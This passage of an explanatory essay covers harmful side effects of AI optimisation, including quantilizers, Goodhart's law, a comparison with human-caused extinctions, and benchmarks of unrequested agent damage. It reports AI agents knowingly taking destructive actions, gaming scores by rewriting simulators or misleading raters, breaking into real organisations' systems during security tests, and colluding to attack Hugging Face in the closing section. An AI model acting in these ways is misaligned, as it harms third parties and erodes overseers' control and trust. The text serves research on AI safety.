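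In Marklund and colleagues' model, however, this knowledge does not protect people. Like the robot that foresees breaking the vase, the agent may know that the company would hate a blackout, but its objective counts only outages and test results, not the company's wishes. The knowledge would matter if the objective included those wishes, for example by rewarding changes that the company's engineers would approve if they fully understood them. Training would then have to produce a system that cared about their informed approval, and not just the appearance of it.

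Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* argues that training may reward AI systems for appearing to behave well. Suppose a person rates an AI system's answers and is mistaken about 2 of 100 questions. A system that always answers honestly gets 98 good ratings, while one that works out what the person believes and answers accordingly gets 100. The second system needs a better understanding of people, and training rewards it for using that understanding to mislead them. The same could happen with side effects. If reviewers notice a deleted folder but not a weakened safety limit, training will discourage the deletion but not the weakening.

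The argument assumes that developers do nothing specific to prevent this, and that training eventually finds the highest-scoring rule. In practice, a system might learn honesty first and never discover the small advantage of abandoning it. The mistaken ratings create an incentive but don't determine how strongly a model responds to it.

Evidence from 2026 gives some support to both sides. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was much more capable than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic still judged it the company's best-aligned release at the time, by a significant margin on nearly everything it could measure, according to the system card quoted in *Excerpts and notes on mythos model card*. Yet Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model sometimes took worrying actions to get around obstacles, its cybersecurity skill made it better at evading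 restrictions, and people let it work more independently.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes an analogy Anthropic used to explain how greater capability can increase danger. A careful, experienced mountain guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because the novice is unlikely to get anyone as far as the most dangerous slopes.

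A newer agent can be more careful than an older one and still cause more damage on average. Suppose the older agent acts recklessly on one task in 1,000 and causes $100 of damage each time. The newer one does so on only one task in 10,000, but it has access to more important systems and causes $10,000 of damage each time. Expected damage per task rises from 10 cents to $1. For greater capability to reduce expected harm, the rate of reckless acts has to fall by a larger factor than the damage from each one rises.

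Understanding that an action is wrong does not always stop a model from taking it. The best evidence for this comes from a later model, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic found sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it recognised these actions as transgressive while taking them, so better understanding alone would not have prevented the damage.

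Alignment has not improved steadily from one release to the next. Anthropic rated Mythos 5 slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 behaved better overall than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints, but somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of capability. Anthropic changed its training and testing over the same period, so better training may explain an improvement, and new kinds of tasks may explain a decline.

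The seriousness of a side effect also depends on whether people can stop it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) argues that a system that doesn't seek power can do damage only with the power it already has, and won't fight to keep that power when people intervene. Nuclear contamination, for example, is difficult to clean up but doesn't resist being cleaned up. Harm that an agent causes through carelessness should be easier to contain than harm from an agent that resists correction. This is less reassuring when a company gives an agent control of an electricity grid, because the agent then has a great deal of power without seeking it.

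Good behaviour at one level of capability may also be a poor guide to the next. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four forms of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It suggests that they tend to appear in sequence as optimisation becomes more powerful. The grid can illustrate all four:

- Regressional: the plan with the best estimated score is partly a lucky estimate, so it does worse than expected.
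- Causal: a healthy grid has few outages, but cutting the number of outages by loosening the safety limits doesn't make the grid healthy.
- Extremal: the agent moves the grid into unusual conditions, where the normal link between the score and reliability breaks down.
- Adversarial: something works against the measure itself, as when the agent rewrites the simulator that is supposed to test its code.

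The adversarial form is the hardest to detect in tests of weak systems. An outside adversary has reason to wait until testing is over, and an adversary that arises from the system's own optimisation won't appear until that optimisation is powerful enough. The order is only a rough generalisation, but it gives reason to doubt that an agent with a clean record will keep it after its abilities increase greatly.

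### Stopping short of the maximum

If harm comes from optimising too far, one remedy is to optimise less. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, which states that however few bits the designer can supply, optimising some proxy objective by some limited amount gives a better average result than the contemporary value. The law requires only that some of the best uninformed policies actually work better than others, so that there is something to gain by choosing among them.

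In their method, the agent begins with an equal chance of following each of the best uninformed policies and then shifts towards those with higher proxy scores:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(λ × proxy score)

The number λ is the optimisation pressure. At zero, the agent ignores the proxy. As λ grows, the agent approaches full maximisation.

Suppose there are 100,000 ways to run the grid, all equally promising to someone who knows nothing about it. Of these, 50,000 achieve nothing and have a proxy score and a true value of 0. Another 49,999 are useful and have a proxy score and a true value of 1. The last one loosens the safety limits and alters the simulator. Its proxy score is 2, but its true value is −100. (These values use a wider scale than the paper's, which makes no difference to the argument.)

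| Optimisation pressure λ | Chance of a useful policy | Chance of the catastrophic policy | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.001% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 95.2% | 0.04% | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 99.0% | 0.3% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 94.3% | 5.6% | 1.06 | −4.7 |

Moderate optimisation pressure is very helpful because it removes most of the useless policies, but further pressure mainly favours the catastrophic policy. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, as in the three-goods example.

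The law guarantees that a suitable λ exists for a suitable proxy, but it provides no way to find either, and the improvement may be tiny. Developers already use approximate versions of the idea. They often penalise a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour during later training, or they end the training early.

Jessica Taylor proposed a method with a more explicit limit, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by expected score and picks at random from the best fraction q, weighted by how common each action is. With q = 0.01, it chooses from the best 1%.

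No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the ordinary distribution. Expected harm can therefore rise by a factor of at most 1/q, provided that harm is never negative:

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1 ÷ q) × expected harm from ordinary actions

This is a factor of 10 for q = 0.1 and 100 for q = 0.01. In the grid example, a maximiser would choose the catastrophic policy every time. With q = 0.01, the best 1% consists of that policy and 999 useful ones, so the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000, exactly 100 times its ordinary level, and the average true value is 0.90. With q = 0.5, the chance of catastrophe falls to one in 50,000 and the average rises to 0.998.

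The guarantee doesn't require anyone to identify the dangerous actions. As *Embedded Agency* points out, a designer can trust a whole class of actions without trusting any particular one. Taylor also proved that no other method offers a better guarantee of this type. For any given limit on how many times likelier than usual an action can become, quantilizing produces the highest expected score. *When to use quantilization* explains that subtracting a penalty for unusual actions and then choosing the best one isn't enough, because the agent would still settle on one action, and that action might carry all of the hidden harm.

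Designers must still choose q and estimate how harmful ordinary actions are. *Embedded Agency* raises this as a serious difficulty, since setting q to 0.5 in the imaginary grid relies on knowing exactly how many policies are catastrophic. The distribution of ordinary actions matters just as much. MIRI notes that a quantilizer will avoid handing its task to a powerful maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under that distribution. This protection weakens once people routinely delegate work to AI agents.

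Unseen benefits can also undermine the guarantee. Suppose 1% of ordinary actions each do 1,000 units of unseen good, another 1% each do 1,000 units of unseen harm, and the rest do neither. The average unseen effect is zero, but the 1% with the highest proxy scores might all be harmful. *When to use quantilization* shows that if unseen effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the ordinary distribution provides any guarantee. If the possible harm has a fixed limit, a maximiser has a guarantee too, and quantilizing may sacrifice performance for little reason.

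Quantilization also gives weaker protection when an agent makes repeated decisions. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps, each of which a person would take once in 1,000 times. The ordinary chance of all three is one in a billion. An agent that quantilizes each step separately with q = 0.01 may take each with a probability of one in ten, which makes the chance of disaster one in 1,000, a million times higher. Drawing a complete plan instead would limit the increase to a factor of 100, but the designer would then need a distribution of complete human plans.

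A quantilizer's limit on harm also limits what it can achieve. If people would think of a particular cancer cure once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose it at most once in ten million. Lowering q makes the discovery more likely, but weakens the protection against harm by the same factor.

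## The comparison with human effects on other species

The arguments so far rest mostly on models with invented numbers. There is also a real case in which one party became far better at steering the world than everything around it. Humans have driven many other species to extinction, usually without meaning to, and writers on AI risk often suggest that powerful AI systems could do the same to humans. The argument has four premises:

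1. Humans steer the world better than any other species does.
2. Humans have rarely aimed to make a species extinct.
3. Many species have become extinct anyway because of what humans did.
4. A far more capable AI system would stand to humans in much the same way as humans stand to other species.

If all four are true, such a system could destroy humanity without aiming to. The first three can be tested against evidence from biology and history. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth, which concerns machines that don't exist yet.

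### What humans have done to other species

Bacteria changed the planet more than humans have when they filled the air with oxygen more than two billion years ago. But only humans can steer, meaning that they can choose a result, such as powering a distant city with a desert river, and then bring it about. Even humans often fail against particular species, as most cities' efforts to get rid of rats show.

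A few extinctions were deliberate, or nearly so. From 1888 to 1909, Tasmania's government paid a bounty for dead thylacines, striped marsupial predators also known as Tasmanian tigers. The last known one died in a zoo in 1936. Health workers are now close to eradicating Guinea worm, a human parasite. Such cases are rare, although people often kill animals on purpose. Whalers meant to kill whales, but they stood to lose money if a whole species disappeared.

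The main record of losses is the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which grades species by their risk of extinction. Species graded vulnerable, endangered or critically endangered count as threatened. The figures below come from IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025); Artensterben's *2026* (2026), a specialist blog's account of the July update; and 5-tv.ru's *Земля вымирает*, a Russian news report on the update of 3 December 2026.

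| Update | Species assessed | Threatened species | Share threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 172,620 | 48,646 | 28.2% |
| July 2026 | 175,909 | 49,505 | 28.1% |
| December 2026 | 180,090 | 50,633 | 28.1% |

The number of threatened species keeps rising largely because assessors examine more species. The share of assessed species that are threatened has hardly changed, but it differs greatly between groups. TSN's *Земля наближається до масового вимирання*, a Ukrainian report, gives 11% for birds, 26% for mammals, 41% for amphibians and 71% for cycads, an ancient group of palm-like plants. ABC Color's *La actualización de la Lista Roja eleva a más de 49.500* (2026) puts the number of species already lost at 951 as of July, including 83 that are extinct only in the wild. These figures leave out most species, because assessors have examined less than a tenth of those that biologists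 have named.

The 2019 global assessment by IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reports on the state of nature, ranked the causes of nature's decline over the previous 50 years. Changes in land and sea use had done the most damage, followed by direct exploitation (such as hunting and fishing), climate change, pollution and invasive species. In the oceans, exploitation ranked first. People who exploit a species want the animals or plants themselves, whereas the rest of the damage is mostly a by-product of farming, building, transport and industry.

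### The dispute over extinction rates

Many biologists believe that a sixth mass extinction has begun. The usual benchmark is the loss of about 75% of species, as in the five largest extinctions in the fossil record. In 2025 John Wiens and Kristen Saban argued that the evidence doesn't show that a sixth is under way.

Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, counted 102 genera, or groups of closely related species, that had disappeared in the past 500 years. That is under 0.5% of the genera they examined, and about three-quarters of those lost lived only on islands, according to Science News' *A sixth mass extinction?*. The pair then studied 912 extinct species. Stolte (2025), in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, reports that extinctions among plants, arthropods and land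 vertebrates peaked about a century ago and have since declined. Most of the lost species lived on islands, where rats, pigs, goats and other animals introduced by people often drove them to extinction. Most threatened species today live on continents, where the main danger is habitat destruction.

Gerardo Ceballos and Paul Ehrlich, whose 2023 study reported accelerating losses of genera, answered that the new count overlooks the broader decline in populations. This is a fair point, since a species can lose nearly all its members without becoming extinct, but it doesn't show that the extinction rate is rising.

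A more direct challenge concerns extinctions that nobody recorded. Franz Essl and colleagues call them "dark extinctions", and University of Vienna's *Shining a light on dark extinctions*, which summarises their 2026 paper, describes them as the rule rather than the exception. A short calculation shows how much depends on them. Biologists measure extinction in losses per million species-years, so a rate of 100 means that a group of 10,000 species loses one species a year. *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* cites an estimate of 150 to 260 for the past 500 years, compared with a natural background rate of 0.1 to 1:

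150 ÷ 1,000,000 × 500 years = 7.5% of species lost

260 ÷ 1,000,000 × 500 years = 13% of species lost

The 951 recorded extinctions are only about 0.5% of the assessed species, but they imply a rate of about 11, roughly ten times the top of the background range. The assessed species are not a random sample, however. If the higher estimate is right, the great majority of lost species disappeared without anyone noticing. Hatfield et al. consider it uncertain whether the present rate is higher than at any time in the past 66 million years.

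The exchange has been bitter. Robert Cowie of the University of Hawaii wrote that playing down a mass extinction "gives support to those who would happily allow it to happen", as The Spectator's *Is extinction going extinct?* (2025) reports. Cowie's objection is to the claim's effects and has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Wiens and Saban were no gentler in titling a rejoinder *Proponents of the Sixth Mass Extinction admit it is unsupported* (2025).

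The comparison with AI requires only that humans have caused many extinctions, not a mass extinction or a rising rate, and both sides accept that humans have caused hundreds. Saban told Stolte that past extinctions are weak and unreliable predictors of the risk a group faces today. If biologists can't confidently project the record from island birds to mainland frogs, nobody can confidently project it to humans and AI. Most of the losses also seem to have come in a burst after humans reached islands. A falling rate is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because some of the most vulnerable species died out before anyone thought of protecting them.

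### How species disappeared without anyone wanting it

Parreys' thermal snail lived only in Lake Pețea in Romania, where warm springs fed the water. People pumped out so much groundwater that the lake almost dried up in 2014. According to Artensterben, attempts to breed the snail in captivity failed, and the last one died in June 2016. The people using the water had nothing to gain from the snail's death or its survival.

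Humans harm other species on a large scale as a side effect of pursuing their own goals. The Straits Times' *Sei whales rebound, swine fever ravages Indonesian pigs* reports on the first global assessment of freshwater molluscs, which covered 5,586 species and found 44% of them at risk. The main threats are pollution and water extraction, particularly for agriculture. On land, people clear forests to grow crops, and the animals that lived there lose their food and shelter even if no farmer touches them.

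Some deaths are closer to the robot's collision with the vase. The vaquita, a small porpoise, lives only in the northern Gulf of California. Fishing crews there set nets for shrimp and for the totoaba, a large fish whose swim bladder sells for a high price in China. Vaquitas get caught in the nets and drown. There were several hundred in the late 1990s, but recent surveys have found only about ten. Different fishing gear could catch shrimp without killing vaquitas, so the harm isn't essential to the task. It continues because changing the gear costs money and enforcing a ban on the nets is difficult.

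Guam lost most of its native forest bird species through a longer chain of events. The brown tree snake reached the island soon after the Second World War, probably in military cargo. The birds had evolved without such a predator, and the snake eliminated them within a few decades. The people who shipped the cargo were not competing with the birds for anything, but their ability to move goods across an ocean was enough to cause the loss. A list of the immediate effects of unloading a ship would not have included the loss of birds thirty years later.

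Killing animals for use follows a different pattern. North America once had billions of passenger pigeons. In the nineteenth century, railways and the telegraph let commercial hunters find the flocks quickly and send the meat to distant cities. The last known bird died in the Cincinnati Zoo in 1914. Hunters wanted the pigeons themselves, so a small change of plan would not have saved them. Each hunter had a reason to want the species to survive, but also to shoot the next bird before somebody else did.

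Being useful to humans has helped some species to multiply. More than 20 billion chickens and well over a billion cattle are alive at any one time, though the last known aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died in Poland in 1627. Large numbers do not imply good lives, and conditions on many poultry farms are poor. Rats, house sparrows and city pigeons have also spread with humans, because buildings and rubbish happened to suit them.

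### Design, training and care

No earlier species chose what humans would be like, but humans design AI. Developers choose how to train a system, then test it and can discard versions that behave badly. On this view, the better comparison is with dog breeding, in which people turned a dangerous predator into a companion.

This is a serious objection to treating AI as an invading species. The best reply is that dog breeders could see most of the traits they selected for and remained in control of the dogs throughout. AI developers select for good behaviour in training and tests, which may not reveal what a system would do with much more power. Dog breeding also had side effects, such as pugs that struggle to breathe because they were bred for flat faces.

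AI systems also learn from human writing, and may therefore end up far more like people than people are like birds. In a Q&A with the Bankless podcast, published as *Transcript*, Yudkowsky called this a distant glimmer of hope. A system that predicts what people will do must understand something about how they decide, and researchers might be able to direct it towards the human values within that understanding. Yudkowsky expects this to be very difficult because morality is not a distinct, labelled part of human psychology. An outside scientist who wanted only to predict human behaviour would not need to separate morality from people's other hopes and fears.

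Like the electricity grid agent, a system could also understand people's values without pursuing them. A model trained on human writing learns how people run factory farms as well as why they set up wildlife charities. Even so, the difference from other species is real, and it should matter most for systems whose behaviour comes mainly from imitating people, and less as developers add more training that rewards results.

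Conservation gives another reason for hope, because people protect species that can offer them little in return. The Arabian oryx, a desert antelope, became extinct in the wild in the 1970s after widespread hunting. Captive breeding and reintroduction have since raised the wild population to more than 1,200, according to Down To Earth's *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*. The sei whale has recovered from about 15,000 mature animals in the mid-1970s to about 45,000. Wiens believes conservation is one reason extinctions have slowed. Only a minority of people have to care strongly about conservation, provided the rest accept the sacrifices it requires.

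In *Transcript*, Yudkowsky replies that human concern for animals came from particular details of human evolution and won't appear in AI spontaneously. Training on human writing could supply some of it. But human protection of animals is a poor standard of safety, because it usually comes late and restores only part of what was lost. The numbat, a small Australian marsupial, has recovered from about 300 animals to between 2,000 and 3,000, but it occupies only 0.04% of its former range. The sei whale population may still be 50% to 70% below its 1956 level. After a similar recovery, the human population would still be more than four billion below its earlier level.

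### Trade and mutualism

Humans can also bargain, which no other species has been able to do with them. In *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023), the AI researcher Katja Grace argued that ants could do useful work for people, such as cleaning hard-to-reach places, but that people don't hire them because the two can't communicate. AI systems can already talk to people, so a powerful one could make agreements with them.

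The economic theory of comparative advantage strengthens this argument, because it shows that a party that is better at everything can still gain from trade. Suppose that in one hour an AI system can make 100 parts or do 50 repairs, while a person can make 1 part or do 2 repairs. For each repair, the system gives up making 2 parts, while the person gives up making only half a part. If the system gives the person 1 part per repair, both are better off.

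The theory assumes that neither side can take what the other has. In an eight-hour day, the person can carry out 16 repairs, and the system would give at most 32 parts for them. If the system could make 1,000 more parts a day with the land and energy that keep the person alive, it would gain more by taking them than by trading. Even without theft, the theory does not guarantee a wage high enough to live on. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 but about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and cars had replaced them. Horses could still pull ploughs, but their work was often worth less than the cost of keeping them.

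Unlike horses, people have property and laws to protect them. AI systems might uphold human property rights if they relied on the same laws in dealing with each other. This would protect people for as long as the systems needed those laws, but once the systems could do without human cooperation, they could agree on new laws that excluded humans.

Two species can also benefit each other without any agreement, which biologists call mutualism. In the highlands of Ethiopia, wolves walk among gelada monkeys and usually leave the young alone, although young geladas would be easy prey. The wolves catch more rodents when they hunt near the monkeys, and the monkeys may gain some protection from other predators. People look after honeybees partly because the bees pollinate crops. An optimist can add that most species neither help nor destroy each other, and that greater capability makes it easier to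 avoid a neighbour as well as to eliminate one.

The fact that some species coexist peacefully doesn't make coexistence and harm equally likely. Most of these species have needs that hardly overlap, and greater capability can create an overlap. Snails and mussels around hydrothermal vents live as deep as 5,000 metres, and for nearly all of history no human activity could reach them. Mining companies now have plans for the seabed, and 125 of the 201 assessed mollusc species that live only at these vents are threatened, as ABC Color reports. AI systems and people would need some of the same land, water and electricity from the start.

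Yudkowsky objects to mutualism because he doubts that humans would have anything a superintelligent system needs. People keep cows because cows turn grass into meat, and nobody yet knows how to design a replacement from scratch. Humans are smarter than cows but are not yet better designers than natural selection, which produced cows. Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems to surpass natural selection and therefore to have no such need of humans. This expectation is hard to test. For now, AI depends on people to build chips, run power stations and repair machines, so mutualism describes the relationship well. How long that lasts will depend largely on how quickly robots can take over this work.

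### The cost of sparing humans

A system that could use resources beyond Earth might be able to spare humanity while giving up very little. Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If the system could collect the rest, leaving Earth its share would be like a millionaire giving up a twentieth of a cent.

Yudkowsky accepts in *Transcript* that a system would spare people if it cared about them even very slightly, but he argues that getting it to care slightly is as hard as getting it to care completely. He compares this to a computer that runs Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time but still needs all of its code.

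The three-goods example shows when slight care would be enough. Let c stand for the resources that humans need, and give it a small weight, w:

objective = ln(a) + ln(b) + w × ln(c)

best amount of c = budget × w ÷ (2 + w)

If w is one in a million and the budget is 12 units, the system leaves 0.000006 units for humans. If it expands into space and its budget becomes a trillion times larger, it leaves 6 million units. Slight concern for humans could therefore leave them with plenty, provided that the system's other goals have diminishing returns. If its objective were a + b + w × c, it would leave humans nothing at any weight below 1, because a unit of a would always be worth more than a unit of c. A weight of zero also leaves them nothing, however large the budget.

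Yudkowsky's comparison with Windows makes a persuasive case that the system has to care about people themselves, because weak concern for something that merely resembles them, such as recordings of happy faces, would not protect anyone. The comparison is less persuasive about how strong that concern has to be. Partly successful training might leave a real but weak concern for people, and the calculation suggests that this could make an enormous difference.

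A system without any such concern might still leave for space and ignore humanity. But Yudkowsky points out that it could start expanding slightly earlier if it first used up the accessible energy on Earth's surface, much as the robot saves a second by breaking the vase.

A powerful optimisation process could harm people by changing the environment they depend on, even if its objective required nothing that they own. People are already harming emperor penguins in this way. IUCN's *Emperor penguin and Antarctic fur seal now Endangered due to climate change* (2026) reports that changes in sea ice could halve the penguin's population by the 2080s. Power stations and cars are changing the ice, although their owners are not competing with penguins for it.

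People similarly need breathable air, fresh water, farmland and a narrow range of temperatures, most of which machines can do without. Heat alone could disrupt these conditions. If machines on Earth used fusion power to produce a tenth as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun, the surface would warm by about 6 or 7°C, even before melting ice and other feedbacks added to the warming. This would take hundreds of times as much energy as humanity uses today, so only industry on an immense scale would pose this danger. At that scale, machines could harm people without attacking them, and avoiding that harm would require continual limits on what the machines did.

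### What the comparison can establish

One of the Bankless interviewers asked Yudkowsky why AI systems couldn't live alongside humans, as humans live alongside many animals. Yudkowsky first responded that such comparisons are "just metaphors" and that AI's relationship to humans will not be exactly like humans' relationship to animals. This caution applies equally to hopeful comparisons with beekeepers and pessimistic ones with pigeon hunters, since an AI system may resemble neither.

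The biological record shows that very large harm is possible without hostility, but it is not a basis for estimating the probability of such harm from AI. It contains only one species with human abilities, whose effects on other species have ranged from the extinction of the aurochs to the worldwide spread of the chicken. The 28% of assessed species that are threatened is not an estimate of humanity's chances. Estimating those would require evidence about AI systems themselves, including what their training leads them to pursue and what they damage when people use them.

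## Unrequested damage by current AI agents

AI agents already answer email, edit files and run commands, so researchers can measure the damage agents do in the process. They usually give an agent a harmless task, then check separately whether it succeeded and what else it changed. Published rates of damage range from about 4% to more than 80%, mostly because researchers choose tasks in very different ways.

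### Changes the user did not authorise

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 simulated office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised. They call any other change "collateral damage", except trivial bookkeeping such as marking an answered email as read.

In one task, the user asks the agent to respond to a client's complaint about a software fault and authorises only a single reply. Four of the eleven models tested also commented on a related support ticket. These models would get full marks on a test that checked only for the reply.

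Each model attempted each task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. Unauthorised changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of successful ones. The second figure depends heavily on ambiguous requests. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two messages with that subject. The agent should ask which one the user means, and any change it makes before asking counts as damage. Because these tasks have no goal that the agent could fail to reach, the scoring treats every attempt at them as a success:

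| Tasks | Runs | Successful runs | Successful runs with unauthorised changes | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 495 | 495 | 192 | 38.8% |
| Clear | 1,716 | 1,477 | 60 | 4.1% |
| All | 2,211 | 1,972 | 252 | 12.8% |

The 4.1% figure is therefore a better estimate of how often damage accompanies real success (95% confidence interval: 2.2% to 6.4%). On clear tasks, damage was far more common when the agent failed, occurring in 85 of 239 failed runs (36%). Much of the damage thus accompanied incompetence, which better models may reduce.

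SABench measures whether an agent stayed within its instructions, not how much harm it did. A stray comment on a ticket counts the same as an email to the wrong customer. Counting only changes visible outside the user's workspace lowers the overall rate from 15.2% to 7.6%. People also disagree about what a request permits. Three reviewers judged 106 changes without knowing how the benchmark had classified them. They reached a clear majority on only 78, and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those.

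The rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although their success rates were similar (85.6% and 90.5%). Gemini 3.1 Pro's caution also led it to stop and ask an unnecessary question on 17.3% of clear tasks. But caution doesn't explain every difference. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both succeeded about 88% of the time, yet their rates of unauthorised changes were 7.5% and 23.9%.

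The researchers also told three models to ask before contacting anyone outside the workspace or changing anything the user hadn't named. On 115 of the tasks, this instruction reduced damage by 52–71% but lowered the success rate by 13–17 percentage points. Nobody answers an agent's questions in SABench, so some of those failures would only have been delays in a real office, where someone could reply.

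### Tasks selected because agents caused harm

Coding agents have caused unrequested damage at much higher rates. In *VERIHARM-BENCH*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on 150 tasks, each with a hidden test for a particular harm. The agents completed 95.1% of the tasks, 37.0% without causing the harm and 58.2% while causing it.

In one task, the user wanted a script that would add the contents of a source file to the end of another file and renumber the lines. Running the script several times must not add the same content twice. An agent met this requirement by making the script empty the source file after copying it. The merged file was correct, and running the script again added nothing, but the user had never asked for any change to the source file. The script could have kept a record of what it had already merged.

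The 58.2% comes from tasks chosen because an agent had already caused harm on them, so it doesn't measure how often agents cause harm on ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues started with 200 ordinary coding tasks. An AI model made small changes to each request, leaving something vague or giving the agent more freedom, and wrote a test for a harm that might follow. An agent then attempted the task. If the agent failed the task or didn't cause the harm, the model revised the request, up to a limit of five versions. This produced 1,046 cases, and AI judges helped select the best 150.

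VeriHarm-Bench measures how often newer agents repeat a harm that an earlier agent has already caused, which is different from how often agents cause harm on ordinary tasks. If agents damaged something on the same 10 of every 1,000 ordinary tasks, the base rate would be 1%, but the rate on a benchmark of only those 10 tasks would be 100%. All four agents tested caused the harm on more than half of the tasks, although none of them was used to build the benchmark, so their weaknesses are not peculiar to one model. The benchmark may miss some damage because it tests for only one harm per task.

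Human reviewers judged 84% of a sample of 25 tasks valid, meaning that the request was realistic, the user would not have wanted the harm, and the test detected the harm correctly.

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a similar search on agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In their main example, a user wants to set up an account with limited privileges for remote access. The agent changes a machine-wide setting so that every account can log in with a password, which makes the machine easier to attack. Vague requests to "clean up" often led agents to delete too much.

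With up to ten rounds of rewording, Jones and colleagues got Claude 4.5 Haiku to cause harm on 72.5% of their starting prompts for operating-system tasks and 60.8% of those for tasks involving several applications. An AI evaluator rated the harm as high or critical for about 9–10% of the prompts. These aren't base rates, because the researchers kept only tasks on which the original wording had caused no harm in five attempts. That suggests harm is uncommon on these tasks without the rewording, but the evidence is weak, since an agent that caused harm 10% of the time would still cause none in five attempts 59% of the time.

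They also tried to exclude simple accidents, such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save". Where an agent wrote out its reasoning, they looked for signs that it had misread what the user wanted and then deliberately taken the harmful step, an error that better control of the mouse would not prevent.

### Helping one person at another's expense

In many workplaces, the person harmed is a third party who has no contact with the agent. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, studied this with pairs of agents that share a software project. One agent, Alice, needs a change to a file that belongs to another, Bob. Alice is supposed to send the request to a reviewer, who is unavailable. Bob has permission to edit the file, but skipping the review breaks the intended procedure. Another team also depends on the file but takes no part in the conversation.

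The agents often helped each other, although nobody had told them to and they had no shared reward. On tasks where the obvious change would break an absent team's software, 43.7% of completed favours did break it, even though a safe alternative always existed. The rate was between 0% and 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and between 25% and 75% for the other three models, so helping does not have to cause this kind of harm.

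Neither agent's reward includes the absent team's interests. However, the broken software resembles the vase in the robot's path more than the competing goods in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because Bob could always help Alice without harming anyone.

Choudhury and colleagues then tried to reduce the harm. In one version of the experiment they penalised harmful favours. In two others they reported the damage after each task, either by listing recently edited files or by identifying the exact change responsible. The table gives results per 100 tasks, calculated from their reported rates:

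| Condition | Favours | Harmful favours | Harmless favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5 | 34 | 43.5 |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5 | 17 | 53.5 |
| List of edited files | 82.5 | 21 | 61.5 |
| Exact cause of the damage | 87 | 18 | 69 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours but also lowered Alice's success rate from 77.5% to 70.5%. Some agents evidently switched to a safe alternative, since harmless favours rose, but others stopped helping. Explaining the damage worked better, because it reduced harm by nearly as much and agents helped more often than before.

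A stricter rule had a much bigger drawback. When Choudhury and colleagues told agents to edit only what their own task required, the agents stopped doing favours, which eliminated the harm those favours had caused. Bob still completed every task, but Alice completed none of the tasks that needed Bob's help.

### Agents that entered real systems

All of this damage took place in simulated offices and on isolated test computers. In 2026, however, several AI agents under test entered other organisations' real systems. Anthropic disclosed three cases in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

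Four AI models were doing security exercises in which they had to retrieve a secret from a fictional organisation's computer. The company that built the exercises told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. Another published malicious software, which 15 outside machines installed. A third broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it identified the organisations as real. The fourth also entered outside systems, after it was unable to abandon its task.

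Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That result doesn't give a useful base rate, because the search was deliberately broad and covered a lot of work in which no such break-in was possible.

In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, but it withdrew that explanation in September. During its run, Claude Mythos 5 clearly acknowledged signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. But when Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. Anthropic concluded that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they were willing to risk harm to finish a task.

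Reminders had only a brief effect. Anthropic replayed parts of the run and added a message telling Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the message was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since.

In a larger incident, described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for another way to get a passing score. They apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. METR, an independent evaluator, cautions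 that it had to rely on often-unreliable AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and that its data did not include all of the agents' messages.

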